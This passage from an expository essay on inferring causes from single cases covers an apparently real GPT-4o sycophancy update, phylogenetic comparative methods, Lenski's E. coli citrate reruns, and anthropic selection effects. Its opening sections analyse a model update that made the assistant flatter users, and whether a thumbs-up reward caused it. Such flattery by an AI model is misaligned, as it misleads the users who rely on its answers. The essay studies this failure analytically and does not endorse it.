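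The remaining evidence is OpenAI's own opinion, which is testimony like that of the Chilean politicians. OpenAI knows far more about the update than any outsider, but it might prefer to say that harmless changes interacted unexpectedly than that it had successfully trained a model to please people. Its admission that it overrode its own testers' doubts is more credible because it is embarrassing, but it concerns the decision to release the model rather than the cause of the flattery. The thumbs-up reward fits both of OpenAI's accounts and has a plausible mechanism, so it is reasonable to think it contributed. The published traces don't show whether it would have been enough by itself.

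### Two runs that would have separated them

An ablation is a training run that leaves out one part of the recipe. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports one, and on 2 May OpenAI was still working to understand the failure. Two extra runs, each scored on a good test of sycophancy, would have distinguished the three explanations:

| Extra run | Thumbs-up reward alone | Combination | Memory or fresher data alone |
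|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe plus the thumbs-up reward | Flatters | Doesn't | Doesn't |
| New recipe without the thumbs-up reward | Doesn't | Doesn't | Flatters |

If both models flattered people, either change would have been sufficient to cause the problem, so removing only one would not have prevented it. If the results were intermediate, with the thumbs-up reward producing half of the increase, for example, the useful question would be how much each change contributed.

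These runs would not have required training GPT-4o from scratch, because OpenAI starts each update from a pretrained model and repeats only the later stages. OpenAI may not have needed the first run, because it had already tested the changes separately. If it had kept the versions from those tests, it could have checked them for sycophancy afterwards.

A substitute that would take less compute is to train the old model a little further with the new reward. König and colleagues warn that such substitutes can measure a different effect. For instance, privacy researchers often fine-tune a model on private data several times as a stand-in for pretraining on it once, which tends to exaggerate how much a model leaks. A thumbs-up reward added at the end of training might likewise have a different effect from one used throughout.

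A fourth explanation is bad luck. Two of the 50 PolyPythias runs went badly wrong, although other runs with the same recipe did not, and nothing OpenAI published rules out that the new recipe usually produces a normal model. Repeating the full recipe with new seeds would test this. If the recipe produced a sycophantic model only 1 time in 10, the chance of three repeats all being sycophantic would be 1 in 1,000.

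Some traces can be collected without extra training, but the developer has to save them. If the new rewards weakened the main one, the model's score on the main reward should have stalled or fallen across checkpoints as flattery increased. If memory was responsible, flattery should have been much worse in conversations that used it. OpenAI published neither comparison.

Researchers can also look for intermediate steps inside the finished model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three kinds of claim about a model's internal activity. If a pattern of activity appears whenever the model flatters someone, the pattern is correlated with flattery. If suppressing the pattern reduces the flattery, researchers have shown that the intervention changes behaviour on the prompts they tried, but not that the pattern is the only mechanism. The claim that suppressing it would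 have changed one particular past reply is counterfactual and requires still stronger evidence. Even a complete account of how the model produces flattery wouldn't show which part of the update caused it.

### Tracing a reply back to its training examples

Influence functions address that last question more directly. They estimate how much a model's output would have changed if one training example had been absent, without training the model again. The calculation starts from the finished weights and uses calculus to estimate how they would shift:

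change in output ≈ (1 ÷ n) × (output's gradient) · (H⁻¹ × example's gradient)

Here n is the number of training examples. The example's gradient lists how fast the model's loss on that example changes as each weight changes. The Hessian, H, describes how the gradient of the average loss changes as the weights change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight and its training data are ten numbers, nine 5s and a 15. If the loss on each number is half the squared distance from the weight, training sets the weight to the numbers' average, which is 6, and H equals 1. The gradient for the 15 is 6 − 15 = −9, so the formula predicts that removing the 15 would change the weight by −0.9. The true change is −1, since the average of the nine 5s is 5.

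The estimate is less accurate for large groups of examples. If the data are five 5s and five 15s, the average is 10. Adding up the predicted effects of removing each 15 gives a drop of 2.5, but removing all five lowers the average by 5. The formula assumes that each removal is a small change to otherwise intact data, and the update to GPT-4o was not a small change.

Researchers can only approximate this calculation for a language model. A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, too many to store, so researchers use simplified versions that ignore most of the relationships between weights. The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, and that without the example it would have ended at a slightly shifted version of the same minimum. But developers usually stop training a large model before it reaches any minimum, and a small early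 difference can lead to very different final weights. These are among the reasons König and colleagues warn that the method's assumptions fail at the frontier.

Influence functions, used cautiously, could still have supplied another trace. If the examples with the most estimated influence on flattering replies had mostly earned a high thumbs-up reward, that would favour an explanation involving the reward. If they were mostly conversations that used memory, that would favour an explanation involving memory. A researcher could check a few of the estimates by retraining a smaller model without the corresponding examples.

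Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty that better approximations of the Hessian wouldn't remove. The model trains on replies it wrote itself, so a different reward early in the run would have changed its later replies. An influence function takes the replies as given and estimates the effect of removing some of them. It therefore leaves out one of the main ways a thumbs-up reward could make a model more sycophantic, which is by encouraging slightly agreeable replies that lead to more agreeable ones later in the run.

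## Evolution: counting and rerunning independent origins

OpenAI's update happened once, so anyone explaining it has to rely on the traces it left. Evolution on Earth has also happened only once, but many traits arose more than once. Powered flight, for example, evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. Biologists can treat separate origins of a trait as repeats, and with bacteria they can create repeats by restarting evolution from frozen samples.

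### Why forty species can be two data points

Suppose a biologist measures 40 bird species and finds that those with long legs tend to have long bills. An ordinary statistical test treats the species as 40 independent pieces of evidence that the two traits evolve together, but related species resemble each other because they inherited traits from the same ancestor, much as language models fine-tuned from the same base model share its quirks.

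*Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (Felsenstein, 1985), which Huey, Garland and Turelli (2019) credit with revolutionising the field, gives an extreme example. Felsenstein simulated 40 species in two groups of 20 close relatives. Two traits changed at random, independently of each other, along each branch of the family tree. An ordinary regression still found a significant relationship between the traits (p < 0.05), although there was none within either group. The relationship came entirely from the difference between the two groups, which acted like two data points, and a straight line fits any two points. Felsenstein put the number of independent points at nearer 3 than 40.

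Sampling species at random doesn't make them independent. If two species that differ in brain and body size each give rise to 100 nearly identical descendants, a random 50 of the 200 are still a sample of two, like 48 cells taken from two mice. A rank-based test, which assumes less about the shape of the data, came close to the same false result (p < 0.065).

Felsenstein allowed one exception, for traits that respond almost immediately to present conditions. Ancestry does not matter for these traits, so each species counts separately. He doubted that traits often respond this quickly.

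### Independent contrasts

His remedy was to compare differences between relatives. Two sister species differ only because of what happened after their lineages split, and nothing that happened on those two branches affects the difference between another pair. The method assumes that traits change by Brownian motion, a random drift in which the variance of the change is proportional to the length of the branch. The difference between two species, called a contrast, is then put on a common scale:

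standardised contrast = (x₁ − x₂) ÷ √(v₁ + v₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the trait values and v₁ and v₂ are the lengths of the branches since the split. The division adjusts for time, because species that split long ago have had longer to drift apart.

In an invented example with four bird species, A and B split 2 million years ago, as did C and D. The lineages leading to the two pairs split 9 million years ago.

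| Species | Leg length (cm) | Bill length (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 13 |
| D | 12 | 11 |

The correlation between legs and bills across the four species is 0.88. For A and B, the leg contrast is (2 − 4) ÷ √(2 + 2) = −1 and the bill contrast is (5 − 3) ÷ 2 = 1. C and D give the same two values.

The next step replaces each pair with an estimate of its common ancestor. The two branches in each pair are equally long, so the estimate is a simple average, which gives legs of 3 and 11 and bills of 4 and 12. If the branches were unequal, the species on the shorter branch would get more weight. An estimated ancestor is less certain than a measured bird, so the method lengthens the branch below it by v₁v₂ ÷ (v₁ + v₂). That is 1 here, so each branch of length 7 becomes 8. The last leg contrast is therefore (3 − 11) ÷ √(8 + 8) = −2, and the last bill contrast is also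 −2.

Four species give three contrasts, and n species always give n − 1. The order of subtraction is arbitrary, so the correlation between contrasts uses distances from zero rather than from the average:

correlation = sum of (leg × bill) ÷ √(sum of leg² × sum of bill²) = (−1 − 1 + 4) ÷ 6 = 0.33

The strong relationship has mostly gone. Within both pairs, in fact, the bird with the longer legs has the shorter bill.

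The calculation needs the right family tree, with branch lengths, and traits that drift in this way. Some of Felsenstein's reviewers found his message "rather nihilistic" because biologists rarely had all this. He offered a fallback suggested by a student at one of his seminars. It uses pairs of close relatives, such as two seals, two whales and two bats, and checks whether the two traits differ in the same direction within each pair. If the traits are unconnected, each pair has an even chance of agreeing, so five pairs out of five would agree by luck 1 time in 32. This method works without a detailed tree but discards at least half of the data.

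*Correlation with a limited set of behavioral niches explains the convergence*, a study of the spider group that includes tarantulas, used pairs of species as a strict first test of whether body features are associated with particular behaviours. A large set of species can be paired in many ways, so the researchers tried 1,000 pairings and kept the highest p-value.

### Two traits that arose together once

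Contrasts can still mislead when one event was very large. Suppose a sudden change in the ancestor of C and D had made both species' legs and bills 24 centimetres longer. The last contrast would be −8 for both traits and the correlation would rise to 0.94, although the other two contrasts would not change. Nearly all the evidence would come from one event. In this case a careful biologist would notice, because standardised contrasts should be roughly similar in size, and −8 is much larger in magnitude than 1.

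The problem is worse for traits that a species either has or lacks. All living mammals have hair and milk glands, and no bird or reptile has either. Each trait probably arose once, in the ancestors of mammals. The usual test compares a model in which the traits change independently with one in which having one trait alters the chance of gaining or losing the other. In 2015 Maddison and FitzJohn showed that the most widely used version almost always finds strong evidence of a connection, even when single events deep in the past are enough to explain the pattern. They call one such history Darwin's scenario. *Inferring Methionine Sulfoxidation and serine Phosphorylation crosstalk from Phylogenetic analyses* describes it as a history in which each trait appears in a common ancestor, and persists in the descendants, for reasons unrelated to the other trait.

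A rough calculation shows how this can look like evidence. A tree of 40 species has 78 branches. If the one origin of milk glands was equally likely to fall on any of them, the chance that it fell on the same branch as the origin of hair is 1 in 78, or 0.013, which is below the customary 0.05. But this is a single coincidence, whether the branch leads to 20 species or to 6,000. It is also less surprising than 1 in 78 suggests, because the branch leading to living mammals is long and a great deal changed along it. Any two of the many traits that only mammals have would give the same result, which is another example of the look-elsewhere effect.

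Biologists disagree about how to fix this problem. Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018), in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, think it goes beyond this one test. They call it "deeply misleading" to present comparative methods as a solution to the non-independence of species, because that view has led biologists to build methods with the weakness they wanted to avoid. They recommend searching the data for singular events as well as testing hypotheses, and treating the family tree as a graphical model, a diagram of what could have influenced what. For mammals, one diagram has an arrow from hair to milk glands. Another has separate arrows to hair and to milk glands from whatever was happening on the branch where both evolved. Both diagrams predict what we observe, so adding more mammals to the data can't help us choose between them.

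More practically, Gardner and Organ (2021) recommended designing studies around traits with as many independent origins as possible and, when origins are few, looking for agreement with evidence from other fields, such as developmental biology. That seems right for hair and milk. If the two are connected, the evidence will probably come from how skin glands develop, not from another count of species.

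In *Reducing the Biases in False Correlations Between Discrete Characters*, Boyko and Beaulieu look for a statistical remedy instead. Any model with a constant rate of change fits poorly when a trait changed once and then stayed the same in thousands of descendants. The test may favour a connection between traits only because the model without one can't account for varying rates. Letting that model's rates differ between parts of the tree makes the comparison fairer.

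The newest proposal, for regression on measured traits, comes from Wang, Edge and colleagues (2025) in *Characterizing and mitigating confounding by unreplicated evolutionary events in phylogenetic regression*. Phylogenetic regression already uses a table of how similar each pair of species should be, given their ancestry. Wang and colleagues also include the table's main patterns (its leading eigenvectors) as explanatory variables, an idea partly from statistical genetics. With Felsenstein's 40 species, the leading pattern would roughly label each species by its group, so the regression would compare species within groups. For the four birds, this amounts to dropping the last contrast, which leaves two that point in the opposite direction. The method would also remove a real connection that is visible mainly between groups. Wang and colleagues use mathematics and simulations to work out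 when it is effective.

### What convergence adds

The evidence that two traits are connected grows with the number of times a trait evolved independently, not with the number of species that inherited it. Suppose long legs are present in a quarter of a family tree, measured by branch length, and long bills arose once, within that quarter. If the traits are unconnected, the chance of this is 1 in 4. If long bills arose six separate times, the chance that all six would fall within that quarter is (1/4)⁶, or about 1 in 4,000. Convergence, the separate evolution of the same trait in different lineages, therefore provides real repetition, and the sample size is the number of origins.

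Even separate origins may not be fully independent. Two related lineages can both evolve a trait because they inherited the same enabling mutation from a shared ancestor, so both origins depend partly on one chance event. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) lists how earlier genetic divergence affects later convergence among the questions that still need work. This question is very hard to answer from living species because the ancestors that did or didn't have the mutation are gone.

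### Twelve populations and one surprise

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in 1989 that replaying the "tape of life" from the distant past would produce a very different living world. Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, took the many cases of convergence as evidence that natural selection repeatedly produces the same few solutions. Nobody can rerun the planet's evolution, but in 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestral strain and kept them in identical conditions. Every day, his laboratory moves a hundredth of each culture to fresh liquid, where the bacteria go through between six and seven generations. Every 500 generations, it freezes a sample that can be revived later.

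Much of what followed supports Conway Morris. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, reports that all twelve populations evolved larger cells and faster growth on glucose, their food. At least three genes had mutated in every population. Each of these changes therefore arose independently twelve times.

The liquid also contains citrate, with about twelve citrate molecules for every glucose molecule. *E. coli* normally can't live on citrate when oxygen is present because it can't bring citrate into the cell. No population evolved this ability for more than 30,000 generations, although each had produced billions of mutations, enough for every single-letter change to its 4.6 million letters of DNA to have occurred many times. Citrate users then appeared in one population. They made up about 0.5 per cent of its sample from generation 31,500, and after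 generation 33,000 a variant that used citrate better multiplied the population's size several times.

When the culture turned cloudy in January 2003, the staff suspected contamination, which had been the cause every time before, so they ended that line and restarted the population from its generation 33,000 sample. The culture turned cloudy again in April. This accidental rerun did not repeat the origin of citrate use, because about 1 per cent of the cells in the frozen sample could already use citrate.

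One success in twelve populations is compatible with a probability of success from 0.2 to 38 per cent. The result also doesn't explain why the trait took so long to evolve. Citrate use might need an extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time. Or it might need a more ordinary mutation that works, or can occur, only in cells that already carry an earlier enabling mutation.

### Restarting from the freezer

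Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) distinguished between these explanations in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* by restarting evolution from cells frozen at different times, none of which could use citrate. If the trait needed only a rare mutation, old and recent cells should evolve it equally often. If it needed an enabling mutation first, cells frozen after that mutation arose should evolve it more often than cells frozen earlier.

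The researchers ran three sets of reruns. In the first, populations evolved for about 3,700 generations under the original conditions. In the other two, the researchers spread huge numbers of cells on plates with citrate as the carbon source and waited for weeks.

| Method | Reruns | Successes | Starting generations of the successes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 72 | 4 | 30,500 to 32,500 | 0.0085 |
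| Plates, 59 days | 340 | 5 | 32,000 to 32,500 | 0.0007 |
| Plates, 45 days | 2,800 | 8 | 20,000 to 32,000 | 0.08 |

Altogether 17 of the 3,212 reruns succeeded. None of the 852 that started before generation 20,000 did.

The p-values come from a randomisation test, like the one for a SAMSON patient's months. The test uses the average starting generation of the successes. In the 340 reruns, for example, this average was generation 32,100, compared with about 28,400 expected by chance. The three sets combined give a p-value below 0.0001. The largest set is the least significant, mainly because one clone (the descendants of a single cell) from generation 20,000 succeeded twice, which lowered the average. But two successes from the same clone also suggest that some enabling change was present by then.

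The researchers also estimated the mutation rate directly, and found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells. If a rate would produce three mutants on average in that many cells, the chance of getting none is e⁻³, or 5 per cent, so the ancestral rate is probably below 3 ÷ 8.4 trillion, or 3.6 in 10 trillion per cell per generation. New tests of later clones that had already produced citrate users in a rerun gave a rate of 6.6 in 10 trillion. At that rate, the ancestral cells should have produced five or six mutants, and the chance of none would be 0.4 per cent. But the estimate for the later clones rests on just two mutants, and at the bottom of its 95 per cent confidence interval the chance of none would be about one half. The rates alone would be weak evidence, and the dates of the successful reruns matter more.

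A general rise in mutation rates would also make later cells succeed more often. To check for this, the researchers measured how often the same clones regained the ability to use the sugar arabinose. The rate was within 1 per cent of the ancestor's.

Citrate use needed both an enabling history and a rare mutation. Even in the later clones, the mutation was several hundred times rarer than a typical change to one letter of DNA.

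### What the enabling change was

Blount later sequenced the genomes of 29 clones from the population. The final step towards citrate use was the duplication of a stretch of DNA, which placed a copy of a citrate transporter gene, normally silent when oxygen is present, next to a switch that is on when oxygen is present. Further copies then strengthened the ability. At least three lineages had coexisted in the population for more than 10,000 generations, and all of them included some cells that could evolve citrate use, though more readily in some lineages than in others. Blount concludes that more than one earlier mutation was involved.

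*Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* links part of the preparation to citrate synthase, an enzyme in the cell's central metabolism. Competition probably mattered too. Citrate users fell from 19 per cent of the population to about 1 per cent at generation 33,000, apparently because other cells had become better at using glucose. Such competition can easily eliminate a weak new ability. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, argue that the innovation depended on the cells keeping their potential to adapt until this competition eased. They also note that after 30 years citrate use had appeared in only one of the twelve populations, and that the reason for the long delay remained unclear.

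### The dispute over rarity

In 2016 Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich challenged the idea that citrate use is rare. They selected for it directly and obtained 46 independent mutants, some in as few as 12 generations, with the same kinds of genetic change. They concluded that citrate use was rare in Lenski's populations because of the conditions there.

This is a good reason not to call citrate use nearly impossible for *E. coli*, even though Blount knew of only one earlier report of a spontaneous mutant. It is a much weaker objection to the reruns. Within each set, old and recent cells faced the same conditions, so the conditions alone can't explain why only the recent cells succeeded.

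Part of the disagreement comes from the word "contingency". *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* points out that a contingent event can be one that is merely unlikely, or one that depends on an earlier event and may be quite likely once that event has happened. The 2016 experiments bear on how unlikely citrate use is, while the reruns bear on whether it depended on earlier events. A trait can evolve easily under one regime and still depend on history under another.

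A rerun repeats only the evolution that followed the freezing of the sample. Reruns from generation 32,000 can show how readily citrate use follows from the enabling mutations, but not how likely those mutations were. Estimating that requires starting again from the ancestor, and the eleven other populations are still the longest such reruns. The method needs samples from before and after the decisive change that revive in the state in which they were frozen. The outcome must also be common enough to appear in the number of reruns a laboratory can carry out. Where nobody kept samples, biologists have to count origins instead, which requires a reliable family tree and several origins that don't all depend on the same earlier event.

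## Life's early start on Earth: allowing for how the case was selected

Lenski's laboratory could restart its bacteria from frozen samples, but nobody can rerun Earth's history from before life began. All known living things descend from a single origin, so anyone estimating how common life is elsewhere has to work out what that one case shows about how easily life begins.

The popular argument that life begins easily relies on how early it appeared on Earth. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (Kipping, 2020) dates the first oceans to 4.4 billion years ago and the oldest undisputed fossils, which are of microbes, to about 3.5 billion. Earth will probably remain habitable for creatures like us for another 0.9 billion years, until the effects of a brightening Sun kill the plants. Life therefore appeared in the first fifth of the time available, which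 would be remarkable luck if life rarely began on planets like Earth.

But intelligent observers took billions of years more to evolve. If evolution usually needs that long, only planets where life began early will ever produce observers. Those observers will all find that life began early on their planet, even if life hardly ever begins at all. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when a case can be observed only if it turned out a certain way.

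### Correcting for the selection

Suppose life begins by either a fast process or a slow one, with these invented probabilities for a single planet:

| Outcome | Fast process | Slow process |
|---|---|---|
| Life begins early | 0.9 | 0.001 |
| Life begins later, but in time for observers to evolve | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Life begins too late or never | 0.05 | 0.998 |

An early start is 900 times as likely under the fast process as under the slow one (0.9 ÷ 0.001). But nobody could have observed the third outcome, in which life doesn't begin in time, on their own planet. Given that life began in time, the probability that it began early is 0.9 ÷ 0.95, or 0.95, under the fast process and 0.001 ÷ 0.002, or 0.5, under the slow one, which reduces the likelihood ratio to about 1.9. If a later start would have left too little time for observers, both conditional probabilities are 1 and the early start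 isn't evidence for either process.

The correction leaves out the fact that life began in time for observers to evolve. The probability of that is 0.95 under the fast process and 0.002 under the slow one, a ratio of 475. Multiplying 475 by the corrected ratio of 1.89 gives the uncorrected ratio of about 900. Whether to use 900 or 1.9 therefore depends on whether the existence of observers on Earth counts as evidence.

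If Earth were the only suitable planet, our existence would count in full as evidence against the slow process. But if there are a million such planets, even the slow process will start life in time on about 2,000 of them, so there will be observers whichever process is real. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, therefore treat the person reasoning as a random draw from all observers. Under this rule, our existence counts only against hypotheses that would probably leave the universe with no observers.

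Brewer and colleagues also show what happens without the random draw. In their example, a woman has spent her life in a cell and knows only that she exists. Her prior (the probabilities she assigns before seeing the evidence) gives equal weight to each tenfold range of values for how often life arises on a suitable planet. From her own existence, she would become 99.9 per cent sure that life arises on more than one such planet in a thousand. They find it implausible that she could learn so much about distant planets from inside a cell.

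### Hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that intelligent life depends on several "hard steps", each of which would usually take much longer than the time available. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) compares the time these steps would take with the 5 to 10 billion years over which stars evolve, and notes that intelligent life should then be rare. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter considered whether the origin of life was one of the hard steps.

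On the few planets where every step happens in time, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, even if some are much harder than others. With n hard steps,

average time of step k = time available × k ÷ (n + 1)

If there were five steps in Earth's 5.3 billion habitable years, the first would come after 0.9 billion years on average and the last after 4.4 billion, which is when humans appeared. If the origin of life was the first step, it would look quick on most planets with observers, even though it would be extremely unlikely on any given planet. The match between the last step and our arrival is weak evidence for the model, because one can choose the number of steps to fit that date.

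In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They draw on historical geobiology, the study of how life and the Earth's surface changed together. They suggest that humans may have arrived late because the environment took billions of years to become suitable for them. They think this makes the evolution of something like humans more predictable than Carter supposed, but they don't claim that our species was inevitable.

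Their proposal could strengthen or weaken the argument from an early start, depending on what determined how long later evolution took. Animals need oxygen, for example, and the early atmosphere had very little. If oxygen would have risen at the same date whenever life began, life could have started later without delaying animals, and the early start is better evidence that life begins easily. If life had to produce the oxygen over billions of years, a later start would have delayed everything that followed, and the selection effect remains. Photosynthesis did produce the oxygen, so the second possibility is at least partly true.

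### What the published odds assume

Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, assume that life has a constant chance of beginning in any given year once conditions allow. Their comparison of a very high rate with a very low one comes down to

likelihood ratio ≈ time within which life had to begin ÷ time within which it did begin

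In their optimistic case, life began within 0.2 billion years of the Earth becoming suitable but could have taken 3 billion, so the ratio is 15. In their conservative cases, it began within 0.8 billion years and had to begin within 0.9 billion, so the ratio is 1.1. They get a ratio of 300 by supposing life began within 10 million years, but stress that there is no direct evidence for this.

The ratio can't rise above these values, however low the rate. If life begins on average once in a trillion years, or even once in a quadrillion, and it did begin in time, it was equally likely to begin at any point in the period allowed. The timing therefore can't rule out even extremely low rates, and the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. With a prior like the woman's, spread from one start per trillion years to one per million, the optimistic case still leaves a 12 per cent chance that the rate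 is below one per billion years. Other reasonable priors gave almost opposite answers. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, had also concluded that the early start was some evidence for common life but far from conclusive.

Spiegel and Turner had to assume how long evolution needs to produce observers. Kipping instead treated it as a second unknown rate and used the date of our own arrival to help estimate it. He then compared fast and slow origins of life, and found a minimum likelihood ratio that holds whatever the rate at which intelligence evolves. If the first evidence of life is early enough, this is

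minimum ratio = habitable lifetime ÷ (2 × time until the first evidence of life)

Kipping's 2020 analysis gave 2.8 with undisputed fossils and 8.7 with disputed carbon traces in ancient crystals. It also slightly favoured rare intelligence, at 3 to 2. In an update, Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, used a new estimate of when the last common ancestor of all living things existed, which other researchers had obtained by comparing genes. (Abiogenesis is the origin of life from non-living matter.)

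| Earliest evidence of life | Age (billion years) | Time after first oceans (billion years) | Minimum ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microfossils | 3.5 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Layered mounds built by microbes | 3.7 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Carbon traces | 4.1 | 0.3 | 8.7 |
| Last common ancestor | 4.2 | 0.2 | 13 |

The ratio of 13 exceeds the customary threshold of 10 for "strong evidence", though its 68 per cent interval runs from 9.9 to 18.4. The ratio stayed above 11 when Kipping varied the assumed lifetime of the biosphere, and fell only to 10.0 when he also supposed that an unknown civilisation had arisen 535 million years ago. He cautions that the date of the common ancestor may prove wrong, and that life could still be rare if planets like the early Earth are rare.

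These checks vary the dates but not the number of steps. The 2 in Kipping's formula comes from assuming two slow steps, the origin of life and the rise of intelligence. With n slow steps, the 2 becomes n, because the first step has to come earlier if more have to follow it. Three slow steps would reduce the 13 to 8.7, and five to 5.2. So the evidence is "strong" only if evolution from the first cell to humans involved no more than one slow step.

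A likelihood ratio of 13 also leaves plenty of room for disagreement, since someone who starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a fast origin should still put the odds at about 77 to 1 against. Brewer and colleagues show that Brewer's earlier formula and a simplified version of Kipping's are compatible. Brewer's uses only the date when life began as evidence, taking our existence and the present date as given, while Kipping's also counts the present date. Adding the existence of observers as evidence makes little difference if there are many habitable planets. Brewer and colleagues conclude that life's early start doesn't rule out that life is rare.

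### The anthropic shadow

Selection may also affect how survivors judge the risk of disaster. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate the rate of catastrophes from their own planet's history will underestimate it, because the worst catastrophes leave nobody to record them. The "shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could observe from the inside.

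In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, an enormous volcanic eruption has a 0.5 chance of happening in a million years, and humans have a 0.1 chance of surviving it. The probability of an eruption that humans survive is 0.05, and the probability that they survive the period at all is 0.55. Only 1 in 11 survivors will therefore find an eruption in their past, while the true probability of 0.5 is 5.5 times as high. If nobody could survive a disaster, the record of it will always be empty, and Ćirković and colleagues say we should have no confidence in estimates based on that record.

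Ćirković and colleagues use this to reject the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees's well-known 1983 argument that particle accelerators are safe because the Earth and Moon have survived billions of years of more energetic natural collisions. They argue that this survival isn't evidence of safety, because we could not have observed anything else.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but denies that survivors should multiply their estimate by 5.5. Survival is evidence too, and it points the other way. Suppose the record covers eleven such periods, with one eruption and no extinction. Here is how it bears on a true rate of 1/11 per period compared with a rate of 1/2:

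| Evidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Humans survived all eleven periods | 281 in favour of 1/11 |
| One eruption in the record, given that they survived | 3.9 in favour of 1/2 |
| Both together | 72 in favour of 1/11 |

The shadow argument uses only the second row. With both pieces of evidence, the best estimate of the rate is the rate in the record.

Thomas makes the same criticism of a 2019 estimate of humanity's natural extinction risk. Our species has lasted about 200,000 years, which favours a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million over one of 1 in 14,000 by about a million to one. If humans needed all that time before they could study their past, correcting for selection would reduce the ratio to 1. Thomas replies that a long and safe past is good evidence of low risk, even if nobody could have studied a shorter one.

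To support this, Thomas imagines a present-day Martian, Jill, who learns about Earth's history. She would have existed even if an eruption had wiped out humanity, so she can clearly count our survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack, an Earthling, knows the same history. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should affect their estimates of the eruption rate.

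### What the dispute turns on

The two sides disagree about whether to treat survival as evidence or take it as given. Thomas relies on the principle that people should match their confidence to the known chances, even when the outcome affects how many observers there are. He acknowledges that this is controversial.

It matters whether the unknown rate applies to the Earth alone or to many planets. If it is the eruption rate of the Earth's own volcanoes, nothing guaranteed that this planet would have survivors, and even Brewer and colleagues' rule would count our survival in full. But suppose a million planets share the same unknown rate, and observers evolve only on those that escape disaster. Some planets will escape even if the rate is high, so under their rule our survival is weak evidence and the shadow applies again. Thomas's principle would still count it. The origin of life is a case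 of the second kind if life starts equally easily on every Earth-like planet, so the correction from 900 to 1.9 is easier to defend than multiplying the Earth's eruption rate by 5.5.

### Missing observers and missing reports

A filter on reporting differs from a filter on existence because the cases it leaves out did exist, and a better study could have included them. Thomas gives the example of David, who seeks out ten people aged 100 on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because David would have found the same thing whether or not the diet worked. If he had chosen ten young people at random and all had lived to 100, that would be good evidence. The cases left out by a filter on reporting include the people David missed, ordinary summers when researchers study only extreme heatwaves, and failed training runs that a developer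 doesn't report.

Planets that never produced observers have nobody to report their histories, but researchers can look for evidence that isn't subject to this selection. For catastrophes, Ćirković and colleagues suggest studying craters on other bodies in the solar system and exploding stars in other galaxies. The Moon preserves craters much better than the Earth does, but they are hard to date, and most of the large ones come from an unusually violent period about 4 billion years ago.

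Sometimes another fact about our own planet helps us allow for selection. In 2005 Tegmark and Bostrom argued that if disasters that destroy whole regions of space were frequent, most surviving observers would be on planets that formed early. The Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, and from this they calculated, at 95 per cent confidence, that such disasters happen less than once in 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas gets a limit of 4.5 billion years by counting our survival directly, so the dispute changes this answer by less than a factor of two.

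Spiegel and Turner say that a single example of life that arose independently of ours, on Earth or anywhere else, would be much stronger evidence than our early start. Suppose astronomers picked one Earth-like planet without knowing whether it had life, and found that life had begun early there too. Our existence wouldn't depend on what had happened on that planet, so there would be no selection to correct for, and the invented probabilities above would give the full likelihood ratio of 900.

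The second origin would have to be separate, since microbes on Mars might have come from Earth on a meteorite, or life on Earth might have come from Mars. Astronomers would also have to report every planet they searched, because one early start among a thousand planets is about what the slow process predicts, while the fast process would produce about 900. Without such outside evidence, correcting for selection requires knowing which outcomes would have left someone to observe them, and how probable those outcomes were under each hypothesis.

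## Which methods a frontier training run can use

Each method depends on a condition that a frontier run may not meet. A developer usually knows which of its own training runs failed, so it can allow for selection more easily than anyone studying the origin of life. But a model doesn't return to its old state when training on something stops, whereas SAMSON's patients usually did when they stopped taking a tablet.

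König and colleagues distinguish four types of validity that help compare the methods. Suppose someone claims that extra mathematics data improved a model's reasoning. The claim has statistical validity if the measured improvement is reliable rather than noise, and internal validity if the data caused it. It has external validity if the same effect occurs in the recipe the developer cares about. It has construct validity if the treatment and the score match the question, so that the test measures reasoning rather than, say, memory of similar questions.

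König and colleagues assess these types of validity for small stand-in models, comparisons of published models, and experiments inside one run. The last column below extends their approach to the other methods.

| Method (case) | Claim it supports | Condition it needs | Does a frontier run meet it? | Sign of failure | Validity most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised repeats (statins) | The treatment caused this patient's symptoms | The case returns to its earlier state | No, because the weights keep the effects of training | Effects last into untreated periods | Internal |
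| Reversal and staggered starts (classrooms) | The treatment changed this behaviour | Behaviour reverts, or treating one behaviour leaves the others alone | Rarely | Untreated behaviours change too | Internal |
| Randomised documents (experiments in one run) | Including an item changes how the model handles it, on average | Each item has its own treatment and outcome | Yes for memorisation, no for general dispositions | Excluded items change too | Internal |
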